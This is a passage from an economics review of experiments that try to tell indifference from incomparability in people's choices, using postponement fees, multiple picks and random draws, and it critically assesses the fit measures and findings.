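An axiom only separates people who contradict themselves from people who don't. The Houtman-Maks index measures how much they do so. It is the smallest number of choices one has to discard so that the rest fit some complete and transitive ranking. Costa-Gomes and colleagues give an example with three items:

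| Menu | Her choice | Choice under the ranking z ≻ x ≻ y |
|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | x | x |
| {x, z} | z | z |
| {y, z} | z | z |
| {x, y, z} | y | z |

Her choice from the full menu conflicts with two of the others, since she had picked both x and z over y. But discarding that one choice removes both conflicts, so her index is 1. (A related measure, the swaps index, also counts how far down the ranking she went. She took y when two better items were available, so it equals 2.)

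### Fewer contradictions under free choice

Among free choosers, 71 percent never contradicted themselves, compared with 57 percent of forced choosers (p = 0.018). The gap was 14 percentage points in each experiment, though statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the data. The average Houtman-Maks index was 0.65 under free choice and 0.88 under forced choice. Both groups were far more consistent than random choosers, who would have scored about 9 and 11 respectively.

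Free choosers had an advantage, however, because they made fewer choices and so had fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this with a measure proposed by the economist Reinhard Selten. For each free chooser, they calculated the chance that someone picking at random from the same menus would avoid any contradiction, then subtracted the average of these chances from the group's success rate. This lowered the free group's rate from 0.708 to 0.609. The forced group's rate stayed at 0.570, because random choices from all 26 menus are consistent less than once in two billion tries. The correction reduced the gap between the groups from about 14 percentage points to about 4, and the researchers report no test of whether the corrected gap is significant.

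The correction is rather crude. A person who postponed everything adds nothing to the corrected rate, just like a person who contradicted herself, and this makes the free group look worse. But the correction also compares people only with random choosers, and the more realistic worry is careful people who occasionally slip. Someone who slips at one menu in 50 will get through 26 menus without a slip 59 percent of the time, and through 13 menus 77 percent of the time. Random choosers would rarely manage either, so subtracting their success rate barely reduces the advantage of choosing from fewer menus.

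A rough calculation suggests that making fewer choices could explain up to half of the 14-point gap, but probably not all of it. Suppose everyone in both groups makes mistakes at the same rate, and any mistake produces a contradiction. If 57 percent of people choose from all 26 menus without a contradiction, then about 74 percent of those who choose from only 14, the average for people who postponed, will also avoid one. About 63 percent of the whole free group would then avoid contradictions.

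Ties may explain some of the rest. A person who finds two headsets equally good may pick one now and the other later, which violates the weak axiom but isn't a mistake. In the first experiment, the researchers asked people after each pair whether they had found the headsets equally good. In the 2014 version of the study, Costa-Gomes and colleagues judged that a quarter of the participants had incomplete preferences, and reported that the difference in consistency shrank when they took these answers into account. The published article leaves the answers out because participants had no strict incentive to admit to a tie.

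Forced choosers also became more consistent with practice. The odds that a choice conflicted with the rest fell by about 5 percent with each new menu, while free choosers did not clearly improve. Excluding everyone's first five menus shrinks the gap between the groups from 14 percentage points to 8. Free choosers postponed the early menus no more often than the later ones, which counts against the idea that they avoided early mistakes by postponing while they were still working out what they liked.

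The best evidence for Luce and Raiffa's explanation comes from a questionnaire about indecisiveness at the end, in which participants rated 22 statements such as "It is hard for me to come to a decision". Free choosers who had postponed scored higher on average (0.435 on a scale from 0 to 1) than those who hadn't (0.360). The researchers also compared the most decisive third of participants with the most indecisive third.

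| Share who never contradicted themselves | Forced choice | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Most decisive third | 70% | 72% |
| Most indecisive third | 47% | 78% |

Forcing people to choose made almost no difference for the decisive but a large difference for the indecisive. Making fewer choices would not by itself explain that large difference. Even if every indecisive free chooser had postponed half of the menus, a constant rate of slips would raise the share from 47 to only about 69 percent. However, people answered the questionnaire after making their choices, so what they had just done may have affected their answers. Someone who had just postponed a dozen menus might be more likely to agree that she delays decisions, and someone who had noticed herself contradicting an earlier choice might be more likely to agree that she finds decisions hard.

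As with the reversals in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, mistakes on near-ties could also produce this pattern, since only free choosers can skip those menus. Their higher consistency therefore suggests that people postpone choices they would have made badly, but it doesn't show whether the options were incomparable or nearly tied.

### Choosing only when one option beats all the others

If people postpone because they can't compare the options, their postponements should follow a pattern. *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral* (Gerasimou, 2018) models a person who chooses from a menu only if she prefers one option to all the others, and otherwise postpones. It also models people who postpone because no option appeals to them or because the menu is too complicated. In the headset experiments, people postponed choosing from large menus about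 as often as from pairs, which counts against the idea that large menus overwhelmed them.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared Gerasimou's first rule with ordinary utility maximization by counting how many of each person's 26 decisions, including postponements, would have to change for each theory to fit. The rule did better for 81 percent of the 54 people who postponed. It was very unlikely to do worse, because these people postponed about 12 menus on average, and every postponement is a mistake under utility maximization. The rule is also more flexible, since there are 4,111 incomplete rankings of five headsets and only 120 complete rankings without ties.

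A perfect fit is more impressive, because someone who mixed choices and postponements at random would almost never achieve one. Of those who postponed, 30 percent (16 people) fit the rule perfectly. However, at least one person in each experiment postponed all 26 menus. The rule fits such a person perfectly by treating them as unable to rank any of the headsets, but a complete lack of interest in headsets would explain the same behavior.

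The working paper by Costa-Gomes and colleagues lists one participant's choices among five headsets, labelled here v, w, x, y and z. In pairs, she chose v and z over w, and all four others over y. She postponed choosing between v and z, and between x and each of v, w and z. She chose z from {w, y, z}, where it beat both others, and postponed choosing from {v, w, y, z}, where neither v nor z beat the other. The researchers present her as a perfect fit, but one answer on their list breaks the rule, because she chose x from {w, x, y} even though she postponed choosing between w and x.

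Her answers look like those of someone who can't compare x with most of the other headsets. But a woman with a complete ranking could give the same answers. Suppose the headsets are worth these amounts to her:

| z | v | x | w | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30.50 | £30 | £29 | £28 | £26 |

She doesn't think close calls are worth settling, so she postpones whenever the two best headsets on a menu differ in value by less than £2. She chooses v over w, which is worth £2 less, but postpones when the choice is between v and x or between x and w. Her decisions also match the participant's other answers, except the choice of x from {w, x, y}, which Gerasimou's rule can't explain either.

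The two explanations are equivalent for this participant. More generally, anyone who ranks everything but postpones close calls will fit Gerasimou's rule perfectly. Costa-Gomes and colleagues say the fit shows that people behaved as if they postponed because their preferences were incomplete, but does not prove that this was the reason.

### The same test with lotteries

Choices from pairs of headsets produced few cycles in the first experiment, so the researchers looked for more cycles in a third experiment at the University of Alicante in 2018 (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022, *Supplement to "Choice, deferral, and consistency"*). Participants chose from all 15 pairs of six lotteries, each with three prizes and an expected value of about €20. For example, one lottery paid €2, €18 or €33 with chances of 25, 35 and 40 percent, and another paid €2, €16 or €50 with chances of 20, 60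 and 20 percent. No lottery was safer than another in a way that would make everyone who dislikes risk prefer it.

This time free choice made no clear difference. Of the 150 free choosers, 27 percent made choices without cycles, compared with 21 percent of the 100 forced choosers (p = 0.368). Among the free choosers, 38 percent of those who postponed at least once had no cycles, compared with 20 percent of those who never postponed.

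The researchers warn against reading the second comparison, which might seem to support Luce and Raiffa's idea after all, as an effect of free choice. People decided for themselves whether to postpone, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. They also made fewer choices, which left fewer opportunities for cycles.

The cycles are hard to interpret because the six lotteries have equal expected values. A person who cares only about expected value is practically indifferent among them, so she has no reason to pay to postpone a choice. She may also pick haphazardly and produce cycles without losing anything. Many people in both groups may have been nearly indifferent in this way. If so, the option to postpone would have done little to reduce cycles, even if some other participants found the lotteries incomparable.

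### What a fee of half a penny can show

In the second headset experiment, a participant paid the £0.50 fee for postponing a menu only if she was among the one in four who won a headset and the computer drew that menu from the 26. Postponing a menu therefore cost about half a penny on average, compared with 0.8 pence in the first experiment. Postponing all 26 menus in the second experiment cost 12.5 pence on average. As in the two-session experiment, people could avoid the effort of choosing for very little money.

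The fee for reversing a choice created another reason to postpone. Suppose a woman has complete preferences but suspects she may be making a mistake. If she chooses now, there is a chance r that she will later want another headset enough to pay for the switch. In the second experiment, choosing now costs her £6 × r on average if the menu counts, and postponing costs £0.50, so she does better to postpone if r exceeds 1 in 12. In the first experiment, the corresponding costs are £4 × r and £1, so the threshold is 1 in 4.

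Few people would pay £6 to exchange a headset for another that sells at a similar price. If the other headset is only slightly better, a buyer will keep the one she has and lose the difference in value. The chance of choosing the wrong headset then has to be higher before postponing the choice is worth the fee.

| How much more the other headset would be worth to her | Postponing pays in the first experiment if the chance exceeds | In the second experiment |
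|---|---|---|
| £1 | It never pays | 1 in 2 |
| £2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 |
| £4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 8 |
| £6 or more | 1 in 4 | 1 in 12 |

These thresholds are easiest to reach when people expect to learn something. Someone who has never worn the headsets could reasonably think there is a 1 in 4 chance that trying them will change her mind by £4 or more. In the second experiment, the thresholds were lower, but participants had less reason to expect to change their minds because they would only see the same descriptions again.

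The first experiment included a check on whether people postponed for good reasons. Five of its 31 menus contained only one headset, so no one could be unsure which to choose. Postponing only exposed people to the fee, because they would have to take that headset in the final phase anyway and could try it whether or not they postponed. Yet 58 people postponed on at least one of these menus. They made up 39 percent of the free choosers who had shown they understood the instructions, and at least two-thirds of those who postponed anything.

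Some of these 58 people may have meant that they did not want the headset, and others may have thought they had to postpone in order to try it. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them, along with three free choosers whose answers looked random. But 46 of the 61 never violated the weak axiom in the choices they made, so most were not simply clicking at random. Including all 61 strengthens the main result, to 72 percent under free choice against 56 percent under forced choice.

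Their postponements are more troubling for measuring incomparability. If so many people postponed when there was nothing to compare, some postponements on larger menus must also have had causes other than incomparability. Excluding the 58 helps in the first experiment, where 30 percent of the remaining free choosers postponed something. In the second experiment, 41 percent of free choosers did, but there were no single-headset menus, so the researchers couldn't tell who would have postponed on those as well.

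*Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024) reports a later experiment that allows a sharper test. In it, 308 people in St Andrews and Bonn each went through 15 menus of lotteries five times. They could not reverse a choice, and postponing one brought no new information. Postponing cost £0.50 or €0.50 if the computer drew that decision.

Two of the pairs had the same prizes but different chances of winning them. In the first pair, one lottery paid €10 with a 30 percent chance and €20 with a 45 percent chance, and the other paid €9 with a 40 percent chance and €24 with a 35 percent chance. In the second pair, each of these chances was half as large. Under the independence axiom, which the standard models of imprecise tastes keep, a person can rank either both pairs or neither.

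People postponed the first pair 59 times out of 1,540 and the second pair 192 times. The fee was the same for both pairs, but the second pair's lotteries were worth only half as much, so if anything people should have postponed the second pair less often. Unless people violated independence, more than two-thirds of the postponements on the second pair must have had some other cause. Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that people may have wanted to avoid the effort of working with chances such as 62.5 and 17.5 percent when there was less to win.

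People postponed most often on the pairs that the researchers had expected to be hardest, and as few as 13 times in 1,540 when one lottery plainly beat the other. The share of participants who postponed at least once stayed at 15 or 16 percent in each of the five rounds, even though their choices became much more consistent. Dohmen and Gerasimou see this stability as possible evidence of what Sen called assertive incompleteness, which further thought does not resolve. But 20 people postponed the pair with the awkward probabilities all five times, and someone who simply dislikes calculating with such numbers would have done the same.

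## Telling indifference from incomparability by letting people pick several options

In the headset experiments of Costa-Gomes and colleagues, indifference looked like strict preference, because people could pick only one headset and had no reason to pay to postpone a choice between headsets they liked equally. Experimenters can let people express indifference by allowing them to pick several options from a menu and telling them they will receive one of those they pick.

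The table shows what a person might do with a menu of x and y under four designs.

| What she may do | She prefers x | She is indifferent | She can't rank them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick exactly one | x | either | either |
| Pick one, or postpone for a fee | x | either | postpone |
| Pick one or more | x | both | both |
| Pick one or more, or postpone for a fee | x | both | both, or postpone |

The three people can all answer differently only in the last design, and only if the undecided person postpones. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026) uses the last two designs and compares people's picks with three rules, two of which describe what undecided people do.

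### Three choice rules

C(A) is the set of options a person picks from menu A, and it is empty if she postpones. Her preferences ≽ are transitive but may be incomplete.

- Utility maximization: C(A) = {x in A : u(x) ≥ u(y) for every y in A}
- Undominated choice: C(A) = {x in A : there is no y in A with y ≻ x}
- Dominant choice: C(A) = {x in A : x ≽ y for every y in A}, and she postpones if no option qualifies

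When preferences are complete, the three rules give the same picks. They differ only when a menu contains options the person can't rank. Suppose she prefers both x and y to z but cannot rank x against y. From the menu {x, y, z}, undominated choice picks x and y, since nothing beats either of them. Dominant choice postpones, since neither is at least as good as the other. (This is the rule that fitted many of the people who postponed choosing a headset, extended to allow for ties.)

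Under dominant choice, a single pair of options is enough to tell indifference from incomparability. If a person is indifferent between x and y (x ∼ y), each is at least as good as the other, so she picks both. If she finds them incomparable (x ⋈ y), neither is at least as good as the other, so she postpones the choice. In larger menus, she never picks either of two incomparable options while the other is available.

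Under undominated choice, a person picks both x and y whether she is indifferent between them or finds them incomparable, so the experimenter needs a third option to distinguish the two cases. Let x be a £20 bundle of gift cards, and let x⁺ be the same bundle with £1 added.

| Menu | Picks if x ∼ y | Picks if x ⋈ y |
|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | x and y | x and y |
| {x, y, x⁺} | x⁺ | x⁺ and y |

This is the small-improvement test again, now based on what people pick. The table is based on the assumption that an extra pound wouldn't let her compare two options she couldn't compare before. As before, the test is conclusive only when y stays among the options she picks.

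*Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) introduced this way of telling indifference from incomparability. Eliaz and Ok wanted to challenge the belief that the preferences people reveal by choosing must be complete. In the right-hand column, the person picks both x and y from the smaller menu, but picks y and rejects x from the larger one. The weak axiom of revealed preference forbids this, so Eliaz and Ok replace it with a weaker axiom. On their reading, two options are tied if a person always picks or rejects them together, and incomparable if she sometimes treats them differently without consistently favoring one. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) applies their method to choices that vary at random.

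The reading relies on an assumption that Eliaz and Ok call regularity. Whenever a person can't rank x and y, there must be a third option that she ranks strictly against one of them but not the other. Without regularity, two incomparable options could compare in the same way with everything else on offer, and she would always pick or reject them together. Choices cannot test the assumption because, according to *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016), requiring regularity places no further restriction on them. Gerasimou points out that if undominated choice with some ties explains a person's picks, so does undominated choice with every tie replaced by incomparability. Dominant choice avoids this problem because replacing a tie with incomparability would change the prediction from picking both options to postponing the choice.

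### Fifty menus of gift cards

Gerasimou offered people six bundles, each of two £10 gift cards for different businesses. There were six kinds of card (two for supermarkets, two for coffee shops, one for a bookshop and one for a choice of restaurants), and each kind appeared in two bundles. People could use all the cards in St Andrews, where the experiment took place, so students were likely to want any of the bundles. Gerasimou made 50 menus from the six bundles: all 15 pairs, all 20 triples and all 15 menus of four.

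In the forced-choice treatment, participants had to pick at least one bundle from every menu. In the free-choice treatment, they could also click "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer drew one menu for each participant and reminded her of her answer. What she received depended on that answer.

| Earlier answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picked some of the bundles, and now takes one of them | that bundle and £2.40 |
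| Picked some of the bundles, and now takes a different one | that bundle and £1.20 |
| Picked every bundle | a bundle drawn at random and £2.40 |
| Postponed | the bundle she now chooses and £2.10 |

Postponing a choice cost 30 pence if the computer drew that menu, or 0.6 pence on average. Participants learned nothing new about the bundles in the meantime. They couldn't leave in the first 50 minutes, so they had little to gain from rushing.

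Gerasimou excluded nine of the 282 participants (141 in each treatment) who had postponed every time or selected every option every time. That left 138 forced choosers and 135 free choosers. The free-choice sessions took place in September 2019 and the forced-choice sessions in January 2020 and September 2021, so differences between the groups may partly reflect differences in who signed up.

The 51 percent of free choosers who postponed at least once did so for 7.3 menus on average. They seem to have looked at the menus first, since they took about 6 seconds to postpone a pair, 10 for a triple and 13 for a menu of four. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), an earlier account of the work, reports the following answers for pairs.

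| Answer to a pair | Forced choice | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Picked one bundle | 83.8% | 74.5% |
| Picked both | 16.2% | 13.5% |
| Postponed | – | 12.0% |

When people could postpone, single picks fell by more than 9 percentage points and double picks by less than 3. Unless the groups differed for some other reason, about three-quarters of the postponements replaced single picks. Undominated choice predicts that people who can't rank two bundles pick both when they have to pick something, so postponements should mainly have replaced double picks. Many undecided people apparently take one bundle when they can't postpone, so forced choice hides much of their indecision even when it allows several picks.

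### Picking several bundles to keep them open

The payment rule differs between pairs and larger menus. If a participant picks both bundles in a pair, a random draw decides which one she gets. If she picks two bundles out of three, she can choose between them herself at the end and still keep the full £2.40. In a larger menu, someone who hasn't made up her mind can therefore keep all but one of the bundles open for free. In a menu of four, paying 30 pence to postpone only adds the fourth bundle to the three she could already choose from later.

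The answers suggest that people used this opportunity. Under both utility maximization and undominated choice, a person who picks two bundles from a triple should also pick both when they appear as a pair, and a person who picks all three should pick both from each of the three pairs inside the triple. Forced choosers picked two bundles from 47 percent of triples and all three from 7 percent. The average triple should therefore contain at least 0.47 + 3 × 0.07, or about 0.67, pairs from which people pick both. Their answers to the pairs themselves give only 3 × 0.16, or about 0.49. (The two averages are comparable because every pair appears in the same number of triples.)

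Mistakes could account for part of the difference, but the payment rule offers a simple explanation. People picked more bundles when they could choose among them later than when a random draw would decide. The rule may also help explain why free choosers postponed 12 percent of pairs, 7 percent of triples and 4 percent of menus of four, though a larger menu is also more likely to contain a bundle that beats all the others.

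Gerasimou considered a rule in which a random draw would always decide among a person's picks, but kept the existing rule so that the experiment would be comparable with the headset experiments. He accepts that this rule doesn't stop people from including inferior bundles, but argues that they gain nothing by it and waste effort. That is true of someone who knows her ranking, but an undecided person does gain, because she doesn't yet know which bundle is inferior. The pairs are therefore the experiment's cleanest evidence, though there are only 15 of them.

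Even with only two bundles, an indifferent person has no reason to pick both rather than just one. Bouacida dealt with this by paying people a fixed amount for each additional option they picked. The payment gives an indifferent person a reason to report the tie, but it also tempts someone with a slight preference to add her second choice.

### Measuring how well a rule fits

Few people follow any rule perfectly through 50 menus, so Gerasimou needed to measure how far their picks were from each rule's predictions. The Houtman-Maks index counts the choices that would have to change to fit the rule. This count is harsh when people can pick several options per menu, because it treats leaving out one of two tied favorites the same as picking only the worst option.

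Gerasimou combines the index with a measure of how similar two sets are, which Paul Jaccard introduced in 1901. If a person picks the set C and the rule predicts the set R, the menu's score is

1 − (number of options in both C and R) / (number of options in C or R or both)

For example, if a person ranks the menu {a, b, c} as a ∼ b ≻ c, utility maximization predicts that she picks both a and b.

| She picks | Options in both sets | Options in either set | Score |
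|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| b and c | 1 | 3 | 2/3 |
| c | 0 | 3 | 1 |

(Gerasimou's earlier account gives the third row a score of 1, but the formula gives 2/3 because b is in both sets.)

A postponement always scores 1 against utility maximization, which predicts that people pick something from every menu. Adding the scores for all 50 menus gives the distance between a person's answers and the rule under one ranking of the six bundles. A computer tries every ranking and keeps the smallest total, called the Jaccard-Houtman-Maks score. Each person counts as following the rule with the lowest score, provided that score is at most 5, which is 10 percent of the maximum. If utility maximization ties with another rule, the person counts as a utility maximizer.

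### How many people each rule explains

In the newest figures, from data that Gerasimou deposited in May 2026, the three rules together explain the choices of about 55 percent of people well. Utility maximization is the best explanation for 33 percent, and one of the two rules with incomplete preferences is the best for the other 22 percent. Gerasimou's earlier account breaks the results down by treatment, and its totals agree with these percentages.

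| Best explanation | Forced choice | Free choice | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximization | 61 | 30 | 91 (33%) |
| Undominated choice | 16 | 7 | 23 (8%) |
| Dominant choice | 0 | 37 | 37 (14%) |
| None within the limit | 61 | 61 | 122 (45%) |
| Total | 138 | 135 | 273 |

The 22 percent is an average over two designs, one of which gave people no chance to postpone. The two rules with incomplete preferences explain 33 percent of free choosers and 12 percent of forced choosers. People who fit no rule may also have incomplete preferences, so neither figure is a direct estimate of how many people have them.

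The evidence for undominated choice is thin. It fitted no one's choices perfectly, and although it was the best explanation for 16 forced choosers, utility maximization scored only 1.4 points worse for them on average. Undominated choice is also much more flexible, with 130,023 distinguishable versions for six options compared with 4,683 for utility maximization, and the scores are not adjusted for this.

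Dominant choice does better, fitting seven free choosers perfectly, while utility maximization fitted three. When one of the rules with incomplete preferences was best for a free chooser, utility maximization scored 5.7 points worse on average. Part of this gap is automatic, because every postponement counts as a full mistake under utility maximization. Gerasimou therefore simulated people who postponed the same menus as each of the 37 dominant choosers and picked at random from the other menus. All 37 real participants scored better than at least 97.5 percent of their simulated counterparts, usually by more than 10 points.

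For 30 of these 37 people, the recovered preferences contained both ties and incomparable pairs. They picked both options in some pairs and postponed the choice in others, as the theory predicts. Gerasimou describes this as the first empirical evidence of the distinction between indifference and incomparability, and experiments that allow only one pick could not have produced it. But, as with the headsets, someone who can rank everything and postpones close calls could also answer this way.

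For undominated choice, 16 of 23 people had preferences that were regular in Eliaz and Ok's sense. This is weaker evidence, because about 80 percent of all incomplete rankings of six options that contain a tie are regular. The bundles also all cost the same, and none was an improved version of another, so the experiment lacked the kind of comparison that makes Eliaz and Ok's test most convincing.

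Gerasimou checked whether the classifications were stable by analysing each person's first 25 menus and last 25 menus separately. Of the 77 forced choosers whose choices a rule explained well, 50 had the same best-fitting rule in both halves and overall. Of the 74 such free choosers, only 15 did. Another 17 moved from a rule with incomplete preferences to utility maximization, and eight moved the other way. Gerasimou suggests that some people learned their preferences along the way. That is possible, but a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine if moves in either direction were equally likely. Because so many classifications changed, the totals for each rule are more reliable than any one person's classification.

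### The people whom no rule explains

The limit of 5 points is a convention. It is cautious in that random picking almost never meets it, since none of 10,000 simulated random choosers in either treatment scored below 13. But the results depend on the limit. Five forced choosers fitted utility maximization perfectly, 20 scored at most 1, 38 at most 2, 50 at most 3, 59 at most 4 and 70 at most 5, with no gap to suggest a natural cutoff. In a 2022 version that used the plain Houtman-Maks index, Gerasimou allowed 15 changes out of 50 and concluded that utility maximization described 100 of the same 138 people well.

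Researchers could also explain more people's choices by adding more rules, but they might learn little about preferences. In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) examined single picks from other experiments, focusing on people who did not maximize utility perfectly. Nearly all of these people's choices could be explained by two kinds of model, one in which people first narrow down the menu and one in which they overlook some options. The models can explain so much because they are very permissive. Suppose someone chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, and then x from all three. One limited-attention model can explain these choices with a ranking that puts x first, and another can explain them with a ranking that puts x last.

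Some of the unexplained participants may have been satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough. Gerasimou looked for people who often picked only the bundle at the top of the list, or whose picks were unusually high on the list on average. Of the unexplained participants, 21 met one of these criteria. The first criterion is not very informative, because it flags anyone who picked the top bundle alone in more than about 28 percent of menus. Someone who carefully picks her one favorite from every menu will pick the top bundle alone in about 36 percent of them if the favorite's position is random.

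Others may enjoy leaving the choice to chance, which they could do by picking every bundle. Seven of the unexplained participants picked every bundle more often than almost all simulated random choosers did. So did eight people who fitted one of the rules, and the analysis may be counting their taste for random selection as ties or incomparability. The experiment offered a random draw only to people who picked every bundle, so the test can't detect this taste in anyone who wanted a draw between only some of them.

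## Checking the two methods against random choice and tests of complete preferences

Other economists have offered a random draw as a separate answer for people who would rather not choose. Halevy and colleagues instead worked out which answers people with complete preferences could give, and counted the answers that did not fit. Neither approach asks people whether they can rank two options or makes them wait, so both help show how far the earlier results depend on the method.

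### Leaving the choice to a fair draw

Cettolin and Riedl asked people in Maastricht, mostly students, to choose between two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. Drawing a ball of the person's chosen color won €15. Participants knew the contents of the first urn, which went from all winning balls to none in steps of five over 21 questions. The second urn stayed the same, and only the colleague who had filled it knew its contents. In each question, participants could pick an urn or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair draw would decide which urn they got.

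Someone who values the second urn like a single known chance of winning, say 40 percent, has no reason to leave more than one choice to the draw, because the first urn's odds change with every question. Suppose instead that someone's estimates for the second urn run from 33 to 47 percent, and she ranks one urn above the other only if all her estimates support that ranking. She can't rank the urns when the first has 35, 40 or 45 winning balls, so she might leave all three choices to the draw.

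The draw has no special appeal for people who follow Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule. Such a person may like a coin flip between a bet on an event and a bet against it, but not one between a known and an unknown urn. If her lowest estimate of the chance of winning is 40 percent for the unknown urn, and the known urn gives her a 50 percent chance, she values the flip at 45 percent and will take the known urn.

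Of the 35 people whose answers Cettolin and Riedl analysed, 48 percent used the draw at least twice, 29 percent once and 23 percent never. They excluded 20 others who made an obvious mistake in the first or last question, but including them gives similar results. People who barely notice the difference between a 40 and a 45 percent chance might also use the draw repeatedly, so they measured each person's sensitivity to odds with 33 other lotteries. Only 3 of the 17 repeat users were insensitive enough for this to explain their answers.

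In a second experiment, a sure €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, and only 10 percent of people used the draw more than once. Cettolin and Riedl conclude that people in the first experiment were not just making mistakes between options of similar value, since both experiments included such pairs.

In a third, the unknown urn paid €20 instead of €15. For someone with linear utility and estimates from 33 to 47 percent, that urn is now as good as a 44 to 63 percent chance of €15. She should want the draw on four questions instead of three, those where the known urn has 45, 50, 55 or 60 winning balls. People used the draw at higher odds than before, but people with complete preferences would also need better odds to match a more valuable urn. A wider range would have been better evidence of incomplete preferences, but the rise in average use, from 2.1 to 2.6 questions, was not statistically significant.

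### Letting people choose the odds

Agranov and Ortoleva (2023), in *Ranges of Randomization*, gave 165 students in California lists of choices, for instance between a sure sum and a lottery paying $20 or nothing with equal chances. In each row, participants wrote a number from 0 to 10. A 10 meant they would get the lottery, a 0 meant they would get the money, and a 3 meant a 30 percent chance of the lottery and a 70 percent chance of the money. Under expected utility theory, a person has no reason to write a number other than 0 or 10 in more than one row.

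Of the 148 people analysed, 72 percent mixed the two options in more than one row of this list. On average, these people mixed for all sums between $5.30 and $11.90. The share was 74 percent in a second list and 64 percent in a third, and only 21 percent of people never mixed over a range in any list. People also mix in choices that don't involve lotteries. Qiu (2019), in *Indecisiveness*, reports that the vast majority of participants mixed €20 paid in a month with at least two of the immediate payments of €20 or less.

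The 72 percent is hard to reconcile with the 10 percent in Maastricht, because people in both experiments chose between lotteries with known odds and sure sums. Agranov and Ortoleva suggest that the Maastricht wording was not neutral, or that people disliked being offered only an even draw. The wording seems the more likely reason. Even if we count only rows where people gave both options a chance of at least 40 percent, 53 percent of the Californians mixed over a range. Most of them would presumably have accepted an even draw. But someone who can't rank two options isn't indifferent between them, and may not want to tick a box to say she is.

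If so, the 10 percent figure may reveal little about how often people can't rank a lottery against a sure sum. That also weakens the argument that the incomparability in Maastricht came from beliefs rather than tastes. The urns offered the same prizes, so only beliefs could make them hard to compare, whereas only tastes could make it hard to compare a lottery with a sure sum. The contrast between 48 and 10 percent therefore seems to favor imprecise beliefs as the explanation, the opposite of what Nielsen and Rigotti concluded. But the Californian results suggest that people have plenty of doubts about lotteries with known odds too.

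### Opposite readings of a price

People may use a random draw because they enjoy it, or because a mixture suits them better than either option. Some models of complete preferences allow for this by dropping an assumption called certainty independence, which says that mixing two gambles with the same known lottery doesn't change their ranking. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* therefore makes a narrower claim than the same economists' earlier working paper. Repeated use of the draw conflicts with complete preferences only if people's preferences also satisfy certainty independence.

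To separate the remaining explanations, Halevy and colleagues report measuring how much people would pay for the draw and counting a willingness to pay of zero as a sign of incomparability. The reasoning is that a person with complete preferences who wants the draw over several questions must strictly prefer it in some of them, since the value of the known urn keeps changing. She should then be willing to pay a little for it. Among the people who had used the draw repeatedly, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third as if they liked randomizing, and the rest fitted both descriptions. If about half of all participants used the draw repeatedly, only about a quarter of all participants gave clear signs of incomparability.

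Ong and Qiu (2023), in *Paying for randomization and indecisiveness*, interpret the same purchase in the opposite way. They used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split €20 and a receiver accepts or rejects the offer. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing. The 96 receivers first accepted or rejected each of 11 possible offers, and then chose a probability of accepting each one, in steps of 10 percent. For at least two offers, 86.5 percent of receivers chose a probability strictly between 0 and 100 percent.

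The computer then drew one unequal offer for each receiver and asked how much she would pay, up to €2, to use her chosen probability instead of her plain yes or no. Of the 47 who had mixed on that offer, 31 would pay something. Willingness to pay was highest among the 10 people who had chosen a 40 to 60 percent chance of accepting. Nine of them would pay, and the group's median was €0.80. Ong and Qiu argue that those who would pay must have been undecided, because an indifferent person would never pay.

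Their explanation is that a receiver is torn between money and fairness. Suppose accepting an offer is worth 5 to her if she thinks only of money and 0 if she thinks only of fairness, while rejecting it is worth 0 for money and 5 for fairness. If she judges each choice by its worst value, accepting and rejecting are both worth 0. An even chance of each is worth 2.5 by either standard, so she will pay for it.

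Other receivers may have paid to punish greed in part, since accepting a low offer with a probability of 50 percent halves the proposer's expected payoff. A receiver might pay for this even if she has no doubt about how much punishment is right.

The two interpretations conflict partly because they concern different things. The torn receiver still feels conflicted, but her worst-case rule gives every option a single value, so her choices look complete. Agranov and Ortoleva point out that economists have derived one well-known model of such caution both from complete preferences that violate independence and from a rule for completing incomplete ones. We cannot tell from a person's purchases which derivation is right for them. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, report that people who like to randomize in one kind of decision tend to do so in others, but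 either a general taste for chance or a general tendency to feel torn could produce that pattern.

Nor does the unanimity rule say that an undecided person will refuse to pay. Take the person whose estimates for the unknown urn run from 33 to 47 percent, and offer her a known urn with 40 winning balls. If she cares only about expected euros, her choices are worth:

| Choice | If the unknown chance is 33% | If it is 47% |
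|---|---|---|
| Known urn | €6.00 | €6.00 |
| Unknown urn | €4.95 | €7.05 |
| Fair draw, after a fee of €0.20 | €5.28 | €6.33 |

Compared with either the known or the unknown urn, the draw is better on one estimate and worse on the other. She can't rank it against either urn, with or without the fee. To interpret a refusal to pay as incomparability, we have to assume that undecided people take the free option. A refusal might also come from someone who prefers the draw, but by less than the lowest price on offer.

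In postponement experiments, paying counts as a sign of incomparability, because an indifferent person has no reason to pay. Someone who can't compare the options may pay to postpone but refuse to pay for a coin toss, because the two payments buy different things. A woman who can't choose between two jobs may see no point in tossing a coin and still pay for another week to think. The table shows what different people would do, assuming that undecided people pay for a toss only if they want to hedge between two ways of valuing the options, as the torn receiver does.

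| Person | Pays for a coin toss | Pays to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Can't rank the options but expects to make up her mind | no | yes |
| Can't rank them and expects to stay undecided | no | no |
| Can't rank them and wants to hedge | yes | if she expects to settle on one valuation |
| Can rank them but her tastes may change | no | yes |
| Can rank them and likes leaving things to chance | yes | no |
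| Is indifferent | no | no |

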